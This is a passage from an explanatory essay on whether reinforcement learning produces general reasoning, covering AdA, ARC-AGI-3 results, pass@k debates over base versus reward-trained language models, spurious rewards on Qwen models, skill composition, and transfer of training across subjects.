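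Two years later, DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team (2023) combined XLand with learning to learn in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. Their agent, AdA, had to discover hidden rules. For example, it might have to hold a yellow sphere in a world that starts without one. Touching a black cube with a purple pyramid would create the sphere, but another combination would destroy an object AdA needed. The task generator could produce more than $10^{40}$ such tasks. AdA got several attempts at each task it faced, and its weights stayed fixed during the tests.

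AdA improved within minutes, over a few attempts, about as quickly as people playing the same tasks. It tried combinations, remembered what happened and used the rules it had found on the next attempt. Its training used no text or human demonstrations. AdA is probably the best evidence that reward alone can produce an agent that learns new tasks quickly.

The team also examined what this depended on. Results improved with larger networks (up to 265 million parameters in the memory component), longer memories, and a pool of 25 billion tasks instead of 200 million. Choosing tasks at random worked much worse than choosing tasks at the edge of the agent's ability, for much the same reason that a language model learns nothing from a question it always gets right or always gets wrong. The agent needed a varied environment, and someone had to build a process that presented the variety in a useful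 order.

AdA failed some of the hand-built test tasks, including some that people could solve. A more basic limit is that all $10^{40}$ tasks use the same physics, kinds of objects and rule format, so their number makes the world look more varied than it is. AdA could not play Breakout or file an expense report. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and his co-founder Javed argue that the world is massively more complex than any simulator. If they are right, building better simulators would not easily remove this limit.

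Supporters of easy paths and hard paths can both cite AdA as evidence. Reward produced a general ability to experiment, which Ngo doubted would happen often. But this took a team of specialists and a purpose-built universe, and the ability did not extend beyond that universe.

### DeepMind's discovered learning rule

In all these experiments, people designed the rule that turns rewards into changes in the network. Researchers at DeepMind trained that rule as well in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar et al., *Nature*, 2025).

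Each agent in the system outputs a choice of action and some extra predictions that have no fixed meaning. A separate network, the meta-network, takes in the agent's actions, its predictions and the rewards that followed, and produces targets. The agent then adjusts its outputs to match the targets. Many agents learn this way in different games, and training adjusts the meta-network so that its targets lead the agents to earn more reward. Over time the meta-network becomes a learning rule, and the extra predictions come to represent whatever is useful for learning.

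A rule discovered on 57 Atari games beat the best human-designed methods on those games. It also worked in environments that weren't used to discover it, including Procgen. On NetHack, a dungeon game with a huge number of items and monsters, it did well enough to place third in a 2021 competition without special knowledge of the game.

The researchers then discovered another rule on 103 environments, adding Procgen and a set of three-dimensional worlds to the Atari games. This rule was about as good on Atari as the earlier one and better elsewhere. It reached human-level scores on Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, and came close to the best existing result on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Rules discovered in very simple grid worlds did worse on Atari. More varied and complex training environments therefore made the rule more general.

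Only the learning rule became general. Each agent that uses it still starts as a random network and has to practise its own game for a very long time, whereas a person learns many things in one lifetime and reuses them.

A better rule also can't learn from rewards that an agent never reaches. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt Crafter to run up to 250 times faster. A standard method could then practise for a billion steps in under an hour on a single graphics processor, and it earned about 90% of the maximum reward. The paper also introduced a much larger game, Craftax, which adds dungeon levels inspired by NetHack. None of the methods tested made substantial progress on the larger game, including ones that reward exploration and ones that choose suitable levels automatically. The agent faces the same problem as the pebble collector, because it has to gather food,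 make equipment and survive several floors before it can find out what the later floors reward.

### Unfamiliar games

A stricter test of generality is to give a system a game it has never played. In a 2026 paper, the New York University computer scientist Julian Togelius and colleagues argued that no current system could play such a game well. According to NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, they think reinforcement learning agents overfit to their training scenarios, while planning programs need a fast, accurate simulation that most video games don't provide. They argue that language models learn mainly from text and have no good way to build up knowledge during a long game.

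Togelius and colleagues say a language model faces "almost certain failure" on an unseen game, according to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*. They propose that a general player should be able to win any of the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store with no more playing time than a person needs. In February 2026, *AI GameStore* ran a similar test with 100 games modelled on popular titles. On most of them, the best of seven language models scored less than 10% of the human average.

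They explain the models' strength in programming the same way. Code has clear rules and tests give immediate feedback, so writing it is a kind of game, and developers have trained models on it extensively. In NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, Togelius discusses the paradox that a model can write a playable game from one prompt and then be unable to play it.

The most closely watched test of unfamiliar games is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and, with no instructions, has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the human baseline is the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. A model's score on a level is the baseline number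 of actions divided by the model's number, then squared. A model that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1%, and using fewer actions than the human earns no bonus.

At the launch, people could solve every game and every leading model scored below 1%. One of these models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 97.1% on a game for which researchers had written supporting software, but 0% on an unfamiliar game with the same software. Knowledge from human text was hindering the models. That spring, GPT-5.5 mistook a puzzle about key combinations for Breakout, and according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, models also mistook unrelated games for Tetris, Pong and Sokoban.

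Togelius and colleagues' verdict has aged badly since then, at least for games of this kind. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning. By December, as Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports, Claude Fable 5.2 led in the standard set-up with 81.2%. Other models scored far higher when the software preserved their reasoning from one move to the next:

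| Model | Standard set-up | Reasoning preserved between moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard set-up lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model in July. This fits the research on learning to learn, because a model with fixed weights can adapt to a new game only through what it remembers. Removing part of its memory therefore makes it look less general than it is.

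It is less clear why the models improved so quickly. Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in July, was the first Anthropic model developed after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles. Practice on one genre would explain its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 improved much less there over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way.

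Other recent models' scores also suggest that this skill doesn't simply come with general reasoning ability. ARC Prize's results page lists similar scores for Claude Sonnet 5.5 (83.9%) and Inkling 2 Small (81.7%) on ARC-AGI-2, an older test with static puzzles, but on ARC-AGI-3 Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44% and Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55%. Differences in set-up have changed scores by a factor of two or three, which is far too little to explain this gap. The developers must have built or trained the two models differently, and targeted practice is a plausible explanation.

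But practice on similar puzzles can't be the whole explanation. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used existing models without changing their weights. Their software made the models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and plan with it. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 99% on the public games. That figure is somewhat inflated, since the researchers used the stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, and the public games seem to be easier than the private ones. Even so, these models could already do most of what the test required, but usually failed to do it unprompted.

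Players can also prepare for a game by reading about it. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on its third attempt, probably the first win by a language model (Kenny, 2026, *An LLM Beat NetHack*). It wrote its own supporting software and could consult the game's source code. NetHack is familiar to language models, but few people ever win it, even when they can consult every guide.

No agent trained from scratch has shown anything like this range. We can't credit the range to text alone, because developers also train these language models extensively with reward, and training on games can even improve a language model's mathematics. AdA learned to experiment from reward, without any text. GPT-6 Astra experiments in far more kinds of game, but it began with a great deal of written knowledge about how people test ideas, so we can't tell from its scores how much of that ability came from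 reward.

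## Whether reward creates reasoning ability or brings it out

The most direct way to find out what reward adds to a language model is to compare the base model with the same model after reward training. If the trained model solves problems the base model could not, it has gained an ability. If it only solves more reliably the problems the base model sometimes solved, reward has brought out an ability the model had already learned from text. Researchers have argued since early 2025 about which of these happens, and much of the disagreement comes from how they measure what a base model can do.

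### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the best-known demonstration in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It began reward training on a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The training used GRPO with 16 attempts at each question. The model earned reward for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answers between the right markers, but not for reasoning in any particular way.

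Over 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on single attempts at AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for secondary school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor. The model's responses also grew to thousands of tokens, and it increasingly checked its steps and tried other approaches. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. In one response, the model stopped partway through its algebra, wrote that this was an "aha moment", and went back to the start.

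The model also produced text that was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and it did less well at writing and general questions. DeepSeek added other kinds of training and examples of readable reasoning to produce DeepSeek R1.

The very large rise in accuracy doesn't show where the ability came from. Base models already do some of what looked new in R1-Zero. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites several studies that found backtracking and checking in base models before any reward training. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba. The question was how many of a town's 900 residents own four particular items. The model first got a negative number of people, wrote that this was impossible and started again. Its second approach ended with 900 = 1924,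 so it tried a third and reached the correct answer, 73.

The researchers picked that response by hand from up to 2,048 attempts. Its last calculation contains two errors of 100 that happen to cancel out. The base model could check its work, but it rarely checked it well enough to solve a hard problem.

### Measuring ability over many attempts

Researchers look for such rare successes with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

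$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A base model that succeeds on 2% of attempts will usually fail a test that allows one try. In 256 tries, it succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.98^{256} \approx 0.994$.

In practice nobody knows $p$. Researchers therefore sample $n$ attempts, where $n$ is at least $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ attempts would include a correct one:

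$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

In the earlier prime-number example, three of eight attempts were correct. In 10 of the 28 possible pairs of attempts, both are wrong, so pass@2 is 1 − 10/28, or about 0.64. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

Training can raise a model's pass@$k$ at small $k$ while lowering it at large $k$. Suppose a base model succeeds on 10% of its attempts at each of seven problems out of ten and never solves the other three. After training, it succeeds on 60% of its attempts at each of six problems and never solves the other four. Its pass@1 rose from 7% to 36%, but its pass@256 fell from 70% to 60%. Most users would prefer the trained model, although it can't solve four of the problems at all, one more than before.

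### Base models overtake trained ones

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in almost all their tests. For mathematics, they compared base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B) with versions that other researchers had trained by reward. They also tested models trained for programming and for mathematics questions with pictures. The trained models did better on single attempts, but as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at $k = 128$.

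The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and followed its progress on competition problems that they had kept out of training:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME 2024, one trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once. Its base model solved the same 19 and four others.

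The way GRPO works suggests why this happens. If a model succeeds on 2% of attempts at a problem, a group of eight attempts contains a success only 15% of the time, and otherwise the model learns nothing from the problem. Training on easier problems still changes the same weights, so the model increasingly uses methods that work on those and may stop using the one that would have solved the hard problem. With 32 attempts per group, the chance of a success rises to 48%. When Yue and colleagues tried this, pass@k at large $k$ improved slightly, but the base model still scored higher there. Making the trained model's outputs more random also helped a little but didn't close the gap.

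Lucky guesses are a worry at such large $k$. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 they checked. On AIME, they found sound solutions to five of six problems, leaving out one ambiguous case. The pattern also held for programming, where passing all the tests by guessing is nearly impossible. Guessing therefore can't explain the whole result, though it probably inflates some of the base models' scores.

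It is less clear how much the lost problems matter. A user can benefit from one correct answer in 256 only with some way to recognise it, such as a set of tests for a program. Without one, people often take the most common answer. *Beyond Correctness* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) reports how accurate that answer was for a Qwen model before and after reward training. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, accuracy on single attempts rose from 71.0% to 76.2%, while the accuracy of the most common answer from 16 attempts fell from 81.2% to 80.2%. But on the harder AIME 2024 problems, the accuracy of the most common answer rose from 13.3% to 17.8%.

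Yue and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek R1. Unlike the reward-trained models, it beat its base model at every number of attempts $k$. A model of this size can therefore learn new methods of reasoning, so the limit they found lies in how reward training finds such methods. They concluded only that current reward training falls short, and suggested that better exploration or longer interaction with an environment might do more.

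### Random rewards and the Qwen models

If reward mostly brings out what a model can already do, it may not even need to be accurate. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, with increasingly bad rewards:

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the original model gave most often | 27.1 |
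| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with half of all attempts rewarded | 21.4 |
| An answer in the right format, whether correct or not | 13.8 |

Training with random rewards, which contain no information about mathematics, produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. The researchers traced part of this gain to a habit the model already had. In 65% of its answers, it wrote a Python program and then predicted what the program would print, although it had no way to run it. These answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. After training with random rewards, over 90% of answers contained code. Making the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4% without further training.

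The random reward could strengthen this habit because GRPO caps how much each update can change a token's probability. Suppose the cap is 20% of the token's current probability. A token at 90% can then fall no lower than 72% in one round, but the cap never limits its rise, because the upper limit would be 108%. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, so on balance common tokens become more common. When Shao and colleagues removed the cap, the model's score rose or fell by chance between runs.

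The bad rewards generally had no effect on Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models or made them worse. These models had no useful code-writing habit that the random reward could strengthen. The sentence about Python cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

Others suspect that the Qwen models had seen the test questions before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) blames this for unreliable results in reward training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random rewards switch Qwen models from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes much of what the paper is trying to explain. Results on newer problems are better evidence. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for true rewards. On AIME 2025, whose problems were written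 after the model's training data ended, the true reward had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Leaked questions would explain this difference. However, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) tested random rewards on training questions that its researchers believe Qwen had not seen, and found that the cap mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are, which doesn't replace a real reward.

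Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to the baseline scores used in this kind of research. They argue that if reward is supposed to improve reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the base model when the base model is given a few worked examples in its prompt, which require no additional training. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score depends heavily on the prompt, and that even meaningless filler text can raise it significantly. Some of the 29.1-point gain from the true reward may therefore come from compensating for a poor prompt.

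A gain on a Qwen model is thus weak evidence that a reward taught the model anything, unless a random reward fails to produce the same gain or the result also holds for other model families. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues say that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models do not reflect real improvements in capability. The same caution applies to the argument about pass@k, since most of the models Yue and colleagues tested were Qwen models, though Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Despite the random-reward results, true rewards may still teach a model something. When trained with the true reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B at first wrote more code, then gradually less as its reasoning in ordinary language became more accurate.

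### Longer training and new combinations of skills

NVIDIA researchers trained models for much longer using a method they called Prolonged Reinforcement Learning, or ProRL (2025). According to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, the extra training expanded what models could solve, but after thousands of steps the gains shrank and performance stalled or declined. The company's next method, BroRL, increases the number of rollouts instead. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, note that ProRL did well on synthetic reasoning tasks that base models handle badly. The choice of tasks probably mattered as much as the length of training, since Qwen2.5-7B's pass@256 had kept falling during training.

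Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, designed tasks that could not have appeared in any base model's training text. They wrote 25 functions that alter a string of characters, for instance by reordering or removing some of them, and gave the functions meaningless names such as func_16. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned what each function does. After that, the prompts named the functions without defining them, and the model was rewarded for giving the exact output. A Level 2 problem applies one function to the result of another, a Level 3 problem chains three functions, and so on.

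| Training after the model knew the functions | Level 2 accuracy | Level 3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Imitating its own correct solutions to Level 2 problems | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reward on Level 2 problems | 64% | 27% |

The tests used functions that hadn't appeared in the Level 2 training, so the model could not have memorised the pairs. Accuracy on Level 4 rose from 1% to 15%. The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining numbers to reach a target. A model that could do the basic operations of Countdown, but had been trained to combine steps only on strings, solved 35% of Level 3 Countdown problems.

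Reward also substantially raised pass@k on the hard problems, where the model had started near zero. Yuan and colleagues therefore think the earlier results partly reflect the choice of benchmark. If a base model can already solve most of the problems within a few hundred attempts, it has little room to improve, and any new skill on the rest barely changes the average.

*OMEGA* (2025) had found much less. Models trained by reward on separate mathematical skills improved at those skills, but they didn't improve at all on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. Their accuracy also stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. Yuan and colleagues reply that this training never rewarded the models for combining anything. The first row of their table supports this, because reward on single functions barely improved results on Level 3.

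*Composition-RL* (2026) tested the same idea on ordinary mathematics and with larger models. It joined problems in pairs so that the answer to one was a number needed in the other. Training on these pairs instead of the original problems raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter model.

All this training started from models that could already combine skills to some extent. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reward helped a model solve chains of three to five algebra problems if the model had first imitated solutions to chains of two. Without those examples, reward produced no improvement, even though the model could solve each part separately. Similarly, in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), reward alone left accuracy below 3% on chains of four string functions. Supervised practice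 at combining functions raised it to about 40%, and reward then raised it to about 50%.

These results conflict with Yuan and colleagues' claim that knowing the separate skills is enough. One likely reason is that Llama's pretraining data included a lot of computer code, in which one function often takes the output of another. Llama would then have solved some Level 2 problems before receiving any reward, and training could strengthen that ability.

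It is also debatable how new the learned skill is. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, warn that researchers often confuse combining skills with solving longer problems. A model that has learned to apply two functions in order can apply three by repeating the same step. This is a real gain in generality, but far from inventing a new method. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, side with Yuan and colleagues, based on experiments with artificial grammars in which they knew exactly what the model had seen before reward training.

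### Controlling what the model has read

Zhang, Neubig and Yue controlled every stage of training. They started with small, randomly initialised networks of 100 million parameters and trained them on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems, all of which took between 2 and 10 operations. They then applied GRPO to problems of various lengths, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

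On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reward improved pass@1 but never pass@128, close to what Yue and colleagues had found. On longer problems, reward raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points when the model practised on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally. This practice helped even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The gains disappeared when the practice problems were too easy or far too hard. AdA's designers had similarly needed to choose tasks at the edge of the agent's ability.

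The researchers also varied the subject of the word problems. A base model learned to solve long problems about one setting, such as animals in a zoo, but its training text included only the simplest problems about another, such as teachers in a school. If the second setting made up 0.1% or less of that text, reward training on both settings failed to transfer the skill to the second. At 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems in the second setting. The threshold surely depends on the model and the task, but a very small amount of relevant text can determine whether reward training works.

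Reward also worked better after mid-training, a stage in which a base model continues learning to predict text, but on material close to the tasks it will later practise. With the same total computing, mid-training followed by reward beat reward alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Developers of large models commonly include this stage, which makes it harder to tell how much of a finished model's ability came from reward.

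These experiments largely reconcile the two sides. Reward made the model more reliable at problems it had already covered, and extended its ability somewhat beyond them. The researchers suggest repeatedly finding the problems the model can barely solve and training on those. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise holds that introducing problems in a suitable order can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. If this works over many rounds, the starting model's limits need not be permanent.

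### Small improvements over many steps

A simple calculation shows how both sides could be right about the same model. Suppose a base model gets each step of a problem right 70% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the answer. It then solves a ten-step problem in 2.8% of attempts, so training has some correct answers to reward. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 98%, it solves the same problem in about 82% of attempts.

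| | Base model, one attempt | Trained model, one attempt | Base model, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps | 2.8% | 82% | 99.9% |
| Forty steps | 0.00006% | 45% | 0.02% |

On ten-step problems, the base model catches up with the trained model when it has enough attempts, so reward seems only to bring out an existing ability. On forty-step problems, the trained model succeeds almost half the time and the base model almost never does, even though it could already perform every individual step. Steps in real problems are not independent, and models can sometimes correct their mistakes, but the same effect should appear whenever a long task depends on many things going right.

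This also weakens one of Yue and colleagues' arguments. They found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's responses, and inferred that it could already produce them. Their measure averages over all the tokens in a response, so it can hide a few crucial choices that the base model would rarely make. Suppose the base model gives each token in a 1,000-token response a probability of 90%. If we lower five of those probabilities to 1%, the average hardly changes, but the chance of making all five choices is one in ten billion. They also used responses to only two problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* tested several explanations of the gain from reward by intervening in a base model's work on hard competition problems. Its subtitle describes what reward contributes as "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make".

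With unlimited attempts, a base model can in principle produce any text. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and defend their test by arguing that a few hundred attempts is a realistic number. This limit is reasonable for competition problems with short solutions. The test is much less informative about long work, such as the proofs of famous conjectures that AI systems produced in 2026, because a base model might be able to apply every technique needed and still have almost no chance of combining them.

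## Whether reasoning trained in one subject carries over to others

Training a model to make fewer mistakes in mathematics may also reduce its mistakes in law and medicine, or it may improve only its mathematics. Researchers test this by training a model with rewards in one subject and comparing its scores in other subjects before and after. Published results seem to contradict one another, but much of the disagreement comes from studies using different starting models and tests.

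### Reward and imitation on the same mathematics questions

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 published models that did well at mathematics. Most had not made similar gains outside mathematics. Models trained with rewards generally kept or improved their other abilities, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some of them.

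These models differed in many other ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison using one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and about 47,000 mathematics questions. They trained one copy of the model with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers. They trained another copy to imitate correct solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, including its long reasoning.

| Average score on four benchmarks | Base model | After imitation | After reward |
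|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks (conversation, instructions, common sense) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0.)

Both effects look less dramatic in the individual scores. About two thirds of the gain that reward training produced on other reasoning came from one planning benchmark, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Imitation raised that score slightly more than reward did. The base model probably scored low because it often failed to answer in a form the grader accepted. On programming, reward raised the score from 29.7% to 40.6%, while imitation lowered it to 21.9%. On medical exam questions, reward added only 2.6 points.

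Some of the damage from imitation was probably also to the form of the model's answers. The imitating model scored 2.3% on a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an answer contains invented facts. A coin toss would score about 50%, so the model must usually have failed to give a plain yes or no. When the researchers asked for a resignation email, its response was full of words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". Users would rightly find this model worse, but it may not have lost the underlying knowledge.

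The survey's summary index, which divides a model's average relative gain in other areas by its average relative gain in mathematics, can also mislead when the mathematics gain is small. A third copy of the model, trained to imitate solutions without the long reasoning, scored 741.5 on this index for other reasoning, against 79.6 for the reward-trained copy. Its mathematics scores had improved by only about 18% on average, and dividing by such a small number inflated its gain on the planning benchmark. The raw scores are better evidence, and they still favour reward training.

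### Why another group found so little transfer

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a much less hopeful conclusion in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared each of 18 reward-trained models with the model it was trained from. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the subjects the training covered and fell by 3.19 points in the others. But the changes in the other subjects ranged from −27.89 to +24.34 points, so a slightly different choice of models could have changed the average considerably.

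In a more informative experiment, Hu and colleagues trained separate copies of a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on 40,000 questions about mathematics, code or knowledge-heavy subjects. Mathematics training raised accuracy in mathematics by 3.13 points but lowered it by 1.81 points on everything else combined. It improved programming scores but lowered scores on medical, legal and financial tasks. Code training also lowered scores on the knowledge-heavy tasks. Hu and colleagues conclude that gains carry over when two subjects need similar reasoning, as mathematics and programming do, and can vanish when they don't.

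One of their results makes this explanation less convincing. The copy trained on knowledge-heavy questions improved at mathematics but did worse on the knowledge-heavy benchmarks. If even training in those subjects doesn't help, we learn little from finding that mathematics training doesn't help either. The benchmarks may mostly test whether a model with 1.5 billion parameters has stored the relevant facts, and rewarding correct answers can do little to add missing ones.

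The starting models probably explain much of the remaining disagreement. Huan and colleagues started from a base model. Early reward training can teach such a model to work through a question and finish with a clear answer, which helps in almost every subject. The model in the other experiment had already learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek R1, so it had fewer general habits left to gain. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which lacked this preparation, accuracy rose by 6.47 points in mathematics and by 1.41 points elsewhere. They count this as another case of weak generalisation because the two gains differ by about five points, but the small gain outside mathematics was statistically significant.

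The groups also used different baselines. Training with rewards looks especially good when compared with imitation training that damages a model, and less good when its benefits to other subjects are compared with the gain in the training subject. The results are fairly similar where the groups' tests overlap, with mathematics training helping with programming but doing little for medical questions.

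### Which subjects help which

In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 1,000 questions from one of six areas: mathematics, programming, logic, simulation, tables and science. Training on tables raised accuracy on simulation tasks by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics raised it by only 5.0. Overall, mathematics was among the least transferable subjects. Models trained on a random mixture of all six areas did better in every tested area than models trained on any single one.

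They then tried to predict transfer during training. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on subject $i$, a small training step of size $\eta$ on that subject changes the loss on subject $j$ roughly as follows:

$$\mathcal{L}_j(\theta - \eta g_i) \approx \mathcal{L}_j(\theta) - \eta\,\langle g_i, g_j\rangle$$

The inner product $\langle g_i, g_j\rangle$ is positive when both subjects call for similar changes to the network, so a training step on one also lowers the loss on the other. The researchers' method favours subjects whose gradients point in a similar direction to the others'. Averaged across all six areas, it scored up to 2.8 points higher than a method that considered only how much the model was currently learning from each subject. The improvement is modest, but it suggests transfer is partly predictable.

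Gains from training would be unlikely to carry over to other subjects if they didn't extend to new questions in the same subject. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen3.5-4B separately on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. For each subject, they calculated a guaranteed minimum accuracy on new questions from the same source as the training questions.

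Suppose a model answers $m$ training questions $n$ times each, and we can write down everything that training changed in the model using $C$ bits. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its accuracy on new questions is at least its accuracy on the training questions minus

$$\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

If the change takes 5,000 bits and the model answers 456,285 questions 64 times each, the penalty is about 7 percentage points at 95% confidence. The change contains only about one bit for every 90 questions, so the model cannot have improved by memorising the answers. To get such small changes, Zhu and colleagues trained a model by reward in the usual way, then taught its behaviour to a copy with very few adjustable numbers. The copy kept 84 to 97% of the accuracy. The guaranteed accuracies were 9 to 51% above those of the base model.

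This is good evidence that reward teaches a model more than its training cases. But it doesn't guarantee the same for other subjects, where researchers still have to test the model on labelled questions.

### Mathematics training and chat training

Most comparisons change the subject and the kind of reward at the same time. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied them separately, training Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts per run. The reward came either from a program that checked the final answer or from a reward model that scored the whole response without seeing a reference answer.

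| Training | MATH-500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics prompts, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics prompts, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |
| Imitation of mathematics solutions | 65.8 | 62.2 | 5.2 |

Chat training improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did, so most of the gain can't come from practising mathematics in particular. Better formatting doesn't explain it either, because on MATH-500 reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, while answers with sound reasoning but the wrong format were rare from the start. Mathematics training had a slightly larger advantage on the hardest competition problems, reaching 14.3% against 11.7% for chat training. The reward model may also have taught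 some mathematics indirectly, since it was trained on human preferences and people tend to prefer correct reasoning.

Transfer in the other direction was weaker. Mathematics training with checked answers improved conversation less than half as much as chat training did. We would expect this because a program that checks only the final answer gives the same reward to a clear explanation and a confusing one.

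### Training on games alone

In the closest tests of what a simple proxy goal can teach, models receive reward training only on games. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, on two games in *Play to Generalize*. In Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a 10 × 10 board, and the model had to name the best and worst next moves. In Rotation, it saw two views of an object and had to say whether the object had turned by 90° or 180°.

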